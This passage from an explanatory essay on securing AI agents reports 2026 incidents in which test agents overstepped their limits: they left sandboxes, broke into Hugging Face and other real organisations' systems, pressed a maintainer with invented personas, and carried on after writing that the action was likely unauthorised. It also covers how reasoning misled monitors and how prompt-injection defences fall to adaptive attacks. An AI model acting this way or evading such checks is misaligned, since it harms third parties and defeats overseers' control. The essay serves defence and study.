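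This is relevant to containment verification because Moon and Varshney's proof follows IronFleet's style and their system also has a shim. A proof seems to be very good at removing bugs from the code it covers, so the company should spend its testing budget on the parser, the policy and whatever else the proof assumes.

### AI-written proofs

Until recently, the main reason not to verify ordinary software was the amount of work it took. The verified operating system CertiKOS needed nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of kernel code, according to *PROMISE* (2026). *FM-Agent* (2026) reports that the verified file system FSCQ took several researchers about a year and a half.

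AI has changed this quickly. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like system from MIT with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including building a new proof framework. The proof has 1.6 million lines, about eight times as many as CertiKOS's, though it covers more hardware detail. Nobody has to read most of it, because the proof checker Rocq validates every step. After each change to the kernel's source code, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

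The xv6 theorem covers a version of the shell problem. A user can run any unverified program with certain system calls blocked, and the theorem guarantees that the program won't change any files except those it received already open. The theorem doesn't yet guarantee that one process can't leak data to another, and the company with the email agent would probably want that guarantee most.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. The system turned existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, into specifications.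 Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail, and found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

Both projects verified compiled machine code. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) did the same for a complete Linux process on the x86 processors common in PCs and servers. Verifying machine code removes the need to trust the compiler, but it used to be unattractive because the proofs are so long and tedious.

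AI does best when someone else has already decided what to prove. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs of 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a library for reasoning about concurrent programs, but left the lemma statements and surrounding definitions in place. Claude wrote new proofs for all of them in about 380 hours of model time. Earlier systems had proved roughly 12% to 48% of the theorems they attempted, mostly on easier material. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), agents had to write both the code and the proofs for 43 software projects. The best agent completed 27, and on the hardest projects it met none of the specifications.

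Writing the specification is harder still. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix bugs from real reports. With a correct formal specification, its success rate rose from 85% to 95%. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour.

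As proofs become easier to produce, the reliability of proof checkers also matters more. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding flaws in software, including the small core of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and users can run a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of these and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. That proof relies on Lean's official checker and on the consistency of set theory.

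A correct proof checker can still approve a useless theorem. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) therefore urges special care when AI writes both the specification and the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly missed such a flaw. Near the end of their project, they thought everything was done and asked an agent to archive the finished parts. The agent replied that the proof of crash safety was unfinished. The theorem was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every reboot. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

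## Isolating a running AI system

If the company lets its email agent run shell commands, the proof about the agent framework holds only as long as the sandbox works. The sandbox has to block the agent's access to everything it doesn't need while still letting it do its job. Computer scientists were studying this problem long before AI agents existed.

### The confinement problem

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem. A customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data and be sure it won't pass the data to anyone else. Suppose the program calculates taxes. Its author could make it save the customer's income in a file or send it to another program, and an operating system can block both. But the author also sends the customer a bill, and the program could encode the income in the last digits of the amount.

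Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for things not designed to carry information, such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is. The tax program could compute hard for one second to signal a 1 and rest for one second to signal a 0. Another program on the same machine could read the signal by measuring how fast its own work runs. At one bit per second, a 256-bit secret key would leak in a little over four minutes. Noise slows the leak without stopping it. If the second program misreads a tenth of the bits, error-correcting codes can still deliver up to 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits per second, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). At that rate, the key takes about eight minutes to leak.

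Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program keeps no data between runs and calls no other program. Most useful programs do call others, so he added a looser rule: if a confined program calls a program that the customer doesn't trust, the called program must be confined too. Covert channels need separate treatment. An operator can hide the tax program's load by reserving a fixed share of the computer for it, but then other programs can't use that share even when the tax program is idle.

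Yampolskiy applied the idea to AI in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). The tax program leaks only in ways its author planned, but a very intelligent AI might invent new ways to leak information or talk its guards into letting it out. Yampolskiy therefore wanted to restrict people's conversations with the AI as well as its computer. People would ask only questions they could have answered themselves with enough time, and the AI would pick its answer from a fixed list. A choice among *k* answers carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit. Yampolskiy claimed only that this severe restriction might delay the harm from a superintelligence.

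The email agent can't work like this. If a message has 100 places where either of two synonyms would do, it can carry 100 hidden bits, so three such messages are enough to leak the secret key. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that a perfectly leakproof AI would be pointless, because nobody could observe it.

### What a sandbox is made of

Most sandboxes do little about covert channels and concentrate on files, other programs and the network. Engineers usually combine several layers.

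The innermost layer limits a single process (a running program). The operating system gives it an account with few permissions, caps its memory, and filters its system calls, which are its requests to the kernel. These limits barely slow the program. A strict filter requires knowing which calls the program needs, but an agent may install and run nearly anything, so the usual filters are permissive. The default filter in Docker, a popular tool for running containers, blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls.

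A container gives a group of processes its own view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network connection. It starts in a fraction of a second, and one server can run hundreds. But all of them share the server's kernel. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and one exploitable bug in it can compromise every container. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by an engineer who works on container security, states that "Containers don't contain". The post adds that a common mitigation, which makes the container's administrator an ordinary user outside it, may make things worse.

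A micro virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. An intruder who takes over that kernel still has to get past the program that simulates the hardware, and that program can be fairly small. Amazon's Firecracker, one such program, has about 50,000 lines of code, starts a machine in about an eighth of a second, and adds about 5 megabytes of memory overhead per machine. The operator still has to trust the processor and part of the host's kernel, and giving the workload a graphics processor is harder.

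Network rules determine which addresses the sandbox can reach. Something outside the sandbox has to enforce them, or whoever takes over the sandbox can switch them off. The rules also fail if a permitted address passes traffic on to a forbidden one. Restricting network access makes routine tasks harder, such as installing software.

The last layer consists of credentials, the passwords and keys that services accept. An engineer can give each sandbox its own key, which expires after an hour and permits one kind of request. A safer design keeps the key out of the sandbox. The agent sends its request to a small program outside, called a proxy, which checks the request, adds the key and forwards it. Code inside the sandbox can then use the service but can't copy the key. The operator has to trust the proxy and do the tedious work of issuing narrow keys. A single key shared by all sandboxes is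 much easier to manage, but one theft exposes everything, and the operator can no longer tell from the logs which sandbox did what.

An agent inside all five layers still needs services. The email agent needs a mail server and a customer database, and an agent that writes software needs to download packages, the ready-made pieces of code that most programs rely on. Each service has its own bugs and usually has wider permissions than its users. If several sandboxes share a service, anything in it that one sandbox can write and another can read is also a channel between them. Lampson's rule requires the service to be either trusted or confined. A package service is hard to trust because it is a large program that somebody else wrote, and it is hard to confine because its job is to fetch things from the internet.

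### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents in one of its tests had left their sandboxes and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block hacking in its public products, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" and said that network access was limited to installing packages through an internally hosted service.

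OpenAI had wrongly assumed that access to this package service was not internet access. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the service did, and many sandboxes shared a credential for it. OpenAI had also assumed that the agents couldn't communicate, even though it gave them a common place to store files.

There were plenty of warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on May 12 needed a missing file and left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. On May 26 agents reached the internet through the service, and around then an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access. On June 27 a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run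 didn't have to stop. The alert may have looked less serious because a hacking test produces suspicious traffic even when everything is going well.

The run continued until the agents' activity brought the package service down on July 4. OpenAI then found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. Over the next two days, the company rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the one flaw it knew about. It resumed testing on July 7 with the design unchanged, and by 00:06 UTC on July 8 agents were on the internet again.

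The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of its production systems to look for them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI connected this to the intrusion. That was 12 days after the agents got back online, 23 days after the June alert and 55 days after they first reached the internet.

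The independent review by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). But OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so OpenAI's own account is the only source on why the run continued after June 27.

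The test itself contributed, because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also used the board more when they had more computing power to reason with. They rarely gave up, so an agent that couldn't solve its task had a long time to explore its surroundings.

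After July 20, OpenAI moved all workloads in that research environment into micro virtual machines, denied them outbound network access, and removed the environment's package service. It has since restored some access under tighter rules. The new design has two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI designed it on the assumption that an intruder may already have taken over a sandbox or a supporting service.

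### Anthropic's open environment

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, which made up three incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice machine to find hidden text.

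The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which belonged to the testing company Irregular, was online, so Claude could reach the internet without escaping. Each company had misunderstood what the other was providing, and neither checked the connection before the tests.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The registry removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. An internal research model got into an outside system, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

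Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests the day it started looking and found all three incidents by the next day. But the earliest dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent used to pick out relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August, about seven months after the incident, while preparing material for METR, which it had asked for an independent review. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit, but another configuration error kept the quit command from working. The model tried to give up seven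 more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

### An internet connection left open on purpose

Between July 25 and 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the exercise, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

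AISI's sandbox worked, in the sense that no agent got into AISI's other systems or tried to. But AISI was wrong about what a model would do with an open internet connection. It had accepted that risk for earlier, weaker models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. General security monitoring caught unusual outgoing traffic on July 28, at most about three days after the first of these actions, and staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert. AISI now requires a justification for internet access in each test. It is also adding finer network controls and live monitoring of tests.

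METR runs similar tests and reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders (METR, 2026).

### The repairs

The three organisations have arrived at much the same list. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the fullest version, written as rules for every outside partner that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

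The first rule is that the sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, which runs elsewhere, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity". For unreleased models, Anthropic will allow tests that need the internet only if it can work out with the partner whether they can reliably catch and halt a run that goes out of bounds.

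Testers also have to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. This is easy for an environment like Irregular's, where a short script that tries to contact an outside server would have revealed the open connection the first time it ran. An unknown flaw like those in OpenAI's package service is harder to find. Anthropic asks partners to let the model itself look for a way out, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds.

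Such a trial has to be long, because the behaviour may be rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If each trial run had the same chance of showing the problem, 1,000 of them would have only a 4% chance of showing it even once:

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^1000 ≈ 0.04.

Testers have to confirm beforehand that the tasks are solvable. An agent whose target is offline tends to look for another one. AISI found that some of its own prompts had wrongly led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But the agent also went beyond the scope in some runs where it had everything it needed, so solvable tasks reduce the problem without removing it. For the hardest tests, it may also be difficult to show that a solution exists before a model has found one. Judging by the January incident, testers could add a working quit command with little effort.

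Anthropic wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If the stated fact is false, it gives the model a reason to treat every real system as part of the exercise. But instructions may lose their effect as the model works. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder of the permitted scope just before a harmful step, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. The incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so by the end a rule at the top of the prompt would have been thousands of words back.

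Finally, a monitor should watch each run live and be able to end it. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning along with its actions, now page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. That limit would have been short enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first foothold at Hugging Face to control of several groups of servers. The rule would also have changed the outcome on June 27, when the people who received the alert let the run continue.

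OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running on these tests, and estimates that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had tuned its monitoring on this kind of behaviour during the investigation, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would perform in the next incident.

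One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. But in the research model's incident, the monitor relied on the reasoning, and would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't written that it was doing harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning seems sensible, provided the two versions don't fail in the same cases.

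### Poor isolation or misaligned models?

Some people say that in these incidents engineers built insecure sandboxes and left out ordinary precautions, and the models did what a hacking test requires. Others say that the models did things they had good reason to think nobody wanted, and that a well-aligned model would have stopped.

The argument that poor isolation was to blame is strongest for Anthropic's incidents. They would not have happened if the environment had been offline, as Anthropic still believes. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise.

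By September Anthropic had changed its mind about that belief. Its researchers showed the outputs that Mythos 5 had seen during the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, about 1% of the model's reasoning steps had clearly labelled the evidence as real. The researchers then replayed key moments with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that they might be, but it was about as likely to continue. It abandoned its route only when told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and concedes that it shouldn't have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

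Opus 4.7 looks different because it recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. That rate fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator forbade it. A missing line in the prompt explains much of that incident, although a careful human tester would have asked whether they had permission.

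AISI's case is hard to explain by poor isolation alone, since the connection was deliberately left open and the sandbox held. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The numbers are small and the runs weren't all set up alike, but a difference that large suggests that the models themselves behave differently. Training may account for some of the difference. Mythos 5's final training omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. Anthropic left them out partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls the omission a mistake.

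The OpenAI incident supports both readings. The models exploited previously unknown flaws, which is a failure of isolation, but some also wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then went ahead. Other agents read the same message board and refused to take part. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise outside systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. This could mean that the models can identify the limits but need to be told that they apply. The result doesn't show that the models would respect those limits in every setting.

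Both companies accept part of each explanation. OpenAI lists misaligned behaviour and missing safeguards as separate causes, and Anthropic blames operational security along with two faults in its models. An engineer designing a sandbox should put the isolation explanation first, because they can't count on the model's restraint. The proof about the agent framework assumed that the model might output anything, whereas the people who built the 2026 test environments assumed, mostly without writing it down, that the model was not one of the attackers they had to defend against.

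But isolation protects only what the agent doesn't need to access. Even if the company runs its email agent in a micro virtual machine, keeps the keys in a proxy and blocks every address except the mail server, the agent can still email a customer something it shouldn't, because it needs the mail server to do its job.

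## Keeping untrusted text from acting as instructions

The email agent has to read messages from strangers, and a sandbox doesn't stop a stranger from putting instructions in a message. If the agent obeys them, the stranger can use whatever access the company gave it. This is called prompt injection, and it is the technique behind the Copilot flaw that Aim Labs found. In August 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, still put it first among the risks to language-model applications, despite a limited number of incidents (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

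### No boundary inside the model

Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose a web shop looks up orders with a command in the database language SQL, such as "show the orders where the name is ___", and its program pastes whatever a visitor types into the gap. A visitor can type something that ends the name early and adds a command of their own, which the database then runs. This is SQL injection, and the remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with the gap still open, and the database interprets the command before using the name. The command can't change after that, so the database treats anything in the gap as a name.

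A language model never reaches such a point. It computes the probability of each new token from all the earlier ones,

P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ),

and the company's rules, the employee's request and the stranger's email are all in that one list. The agent framework can put markers around the email and keep the stranger from forging them. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples to treat the text between them differently. Nothing outside the model enforces the difference.

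The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's analysis *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. It concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. A "confused deputy" is a program with special access that an outsider tricks into using that access on their behalf. Security engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood of prompt injection and the damage it can do, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

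Giving a model separate inputs for instructions and data would probably not solve the whole problem, because the data still has to influence the answer. An agent replying to a customer, for example, has to consider what the customer wants. Users also sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as when they ask it to do everything on a to-do list.

### Filters and training

A filter is usually a small classifier that blocks incoming text if it looks like an injection. A company can add one without changing the model, and it will stop some crude attacks. But an attacker can rephrase a message in endless ways, which is why David C warns against relying on lists of known bad content. Filters also block innocent text. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the filters PIGuard and Protect AI made agents complete a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks.

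Other filters rewrite the text. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, had a language model remove suspicious instructions from everything the agent's tools returned. They tested this on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that combines 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. The agent, based on GPT-4o, completed 74% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 83% without the filter. No attack succeeded, which the researchers took partly as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were too weak.

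Developers also train the model itself to rank its sources of instruction. Typically the developer's instructions come first and the user's next, while text from web pages, emails and other tool results has no authority. They construct examples in which these sources conflict, such as an email requesting something the user never asked for, and reward the model for doing only what the user wanted. This training adds little or no computation when the model runs. It makes the model less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text, but it doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail.

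### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. They let the attacker adapt to each defence by trying candidate texts, checking how well they worked, keeping the best and writing new variants. Programs did this automatically, and more than 500 people also attacked by hand in an online competition.

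| What the defence does | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the prompt, for example by marking which text is which or repeating the user's request | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
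| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the others are mainly for prompt injection. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

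Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages such as plenty of computing power and, against filters, access to the filter's confidence score. The attacker in *AutoDojo* doesn't know which defence the agent uses, learns only whether an injection worked, and gets six rounds of rewriting by a language model. When PIGuard defended an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, this rewriting still raised the injections' success rate from 0% to 28%. The rate was 17% when the user's request spelled out exactly what to do, and 54% when the user left the choice of action to a document.

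Fixed test sets mislead partly because developers may have tuned a defence on the same or very similar attacks. A low attack success rate can also have nothing to do with the defence. Ma and colleagues found that only 0.3% of the fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to it would have looked excellent. The rate can also be low because the agent does very little. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports that a defence called DRIFT had a perfect security record on four small models, each of which completed less than 10% of its tasks under attack.

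Some models may recognise the benchmark. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks that contained no attack in their version of AgentDojo. They suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks.

### Rates in 2026

Published attack success rates for recent models vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, breaks the rates down by both. According to VentureBeat, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

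The rate for repeated attempts is the relevant one for an email agent, because a stranger can send more than one email. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an earlier model from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan: 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time:

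1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 0.99.

The measured figure is lower, probably because some scenarios resist almost everything while others give way quickly.

According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injections, which come from the user, and 97.13% robust to indirect injections, which come from outside material. The email agent faces indirect injections, about one in 35 of which succeeded in those results.

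Other results look better. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best score so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 fixed attacks without any added defence. They caution that this may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since adaptive attackers in large competitions have found successful attacks on every frontier model tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one such competition, in which participants attacked 13 models and could read each model's response before trying again.

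A firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and none succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed for that product, which worked in roughly 60–80% of a small number of trials. By the 3/*n* rule, 720 runs without a successful attack show at best that the true success rate is below about 0.4%, and this bound applies only to attacks from the same source as those tested, which excludes Rehberger's.

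### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

System designs assume that some injections will fool the model, and they limit what the model can do afterward. David C passes on a rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, a company's agent handling a customer's email could read only that customer's records and write only to that customer. It couldn't leak the customer list, even in paraphrase, but it also couldn't check an employee's calendar to arrange a meeting.

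Many useful tasks require both private data and untrusted text. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing these tasks between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a check on where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. The meeting notes contain both the name of the document and Bob's email address. In simplified form, CaMeL works like this:

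1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program:
   - notes = FindNotes("last meeting")
   - name = Ask("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
   - address = Ask("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
   - file = Fetch(name)
   - SendEmail(address, file)
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable that the privileged model never reads, so nothing in the notes can add a step.
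3. The interpreter passes each Ask to the quarantined model, which reads the notes and returns a value of the required type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. If it computes *c* from *a* and *b*, then sources(*c*) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*) and readers(*c*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*). The address is therefore labelled as coming from the notes.
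5. Before SendEmail runs, the interpreter checks a policy. For example, it may send the file only if the user already trusts the address and the recipient may read the file. Otherwise it asks the user.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes so that the quarantined model returns the attacker's address. With only the two models, the document would go to the attacker. CaMeL stops at step 5 because the user doesn't know the address. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to name the wrong document. If Bob is allowed to read that document, the check passes and he receives it.

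This protection, like Moon and Varshney's proof about an agent framework, doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, untrusted data can affect which planned branches the program takes but can't add new ones.

### What CaMeL costs

In CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o, no AgentDojo attack succeeded and the agent completed 53.6% of the ordinary tasks. In a separate run by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the undefended agent completed 83%. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that a task on Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 without it, and that CaMeL used more than ten times as many input tokens. An adapted version of CaMeL in *SecureClaw* (2026) stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

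Some tasks are lost because the privileged model has to write its program without seeing the data, so the program must account in advance for how the notes are laid out and what might go wrong. The loss seems to be smaller for stronger models. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

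Those agents ran without policies on data, so they had the protection of step 2 but not of step 5. Adding policies can reduce task success much more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

Xu and colleagues tested similar designs on 15 models, most of them small enough to run on a company's own machines. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, but on one model 68% of its runs ended without a working program. Three other designs, in which the agent's own model writes the permissions or the list of expected actions, let through between 214 and 676 attacks. A mistake in a list of permissions can let an attack in, whereas a faulty CaMeL program usually just makes the task fail.

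Xu and colleagues' own design, CapLite, uses fixed rules to derive permissions from the tool descriptions. It sends, pays or deletes something only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or object, or the user confirms it. It would have to ask the user about Bob's address, which appears only in the notes. No attack succeeded, and CapLite used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL. But it completed 29% of tasks under attack, about the same as CaMeL's 27% and well below the undefended agents' 50%.

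### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated, and the third sent messages. The coordinator put the database's contents into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the database became part of the messaging agent's plan, and the agent sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass such data separately from the request, so that the receiving agent's planner can't read it. None of the attacks in their benchmark then succeeded on any of the five models.

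Label tracking can also miss leaks. Garby and colleagues show that a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, and that CaMeL's labels can miss this. They built an agent framework in Lean and proved that its labels account for such cases. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks.

Someone also has to write the policies, and users have to respond when the interpreter prompts them for approval. Step 5 protects very little if users approve everything, and Willison worries that they will start to do so after seeing many of these prompts.

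### Actions and answers

With those gaps closed, a company can guarantee that, whatever untrusted text the agent reads, it will take only actions that are in the plan made from the trusted request and that satisfy the policy. For example, no email can make the agent delete a database if the plan contains no such step, or send a file to someone who isn't allowed to read it under the policy. The company doesn't have to predict what attackers will write. But the guarantee is only as good as the plan and the policy, so it offers little protection if the trusted request is to "do whatever this email says".

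The company can't get the same guarantee that a summary is faithful. If an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's email, the quarantined model has to read the email, and text hidden in it may make the model leave out a price increase or invent a deadline, even though the agent takes only the permitted action. AgentDojo includes an attack like this, whose only goal is to get a particular sentence into the agent's answer. Xu and colleagues state that CapLite doesn't defend against it.

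Labels can't solve this, because they protect a decision by keeping untrusted text from affecting it, and a useful summary of an email has to depend on the email. A label can show the employee that the summary comes from an outside email. But if the summary gives a false account number and she pays the invoice herself, the agent's policy can't stop the payment.

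## Tampering with training data and model files

Labels and policies on incoming text protect the email agent from strangers who write to it while it runs. A stranger could also have posted text years earlier on a web page that the model was trained on, or altered the model's file before the company downloaded it. The unwanted behaviour would then be in the weights, and the agent could misbehave without reading anything suspicious.

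Few companies train a large language model themselves. If they download one, many people have had a chance to change it:

- Anyone who runs a website, edits a wiki or leaves comments writes some of the text.
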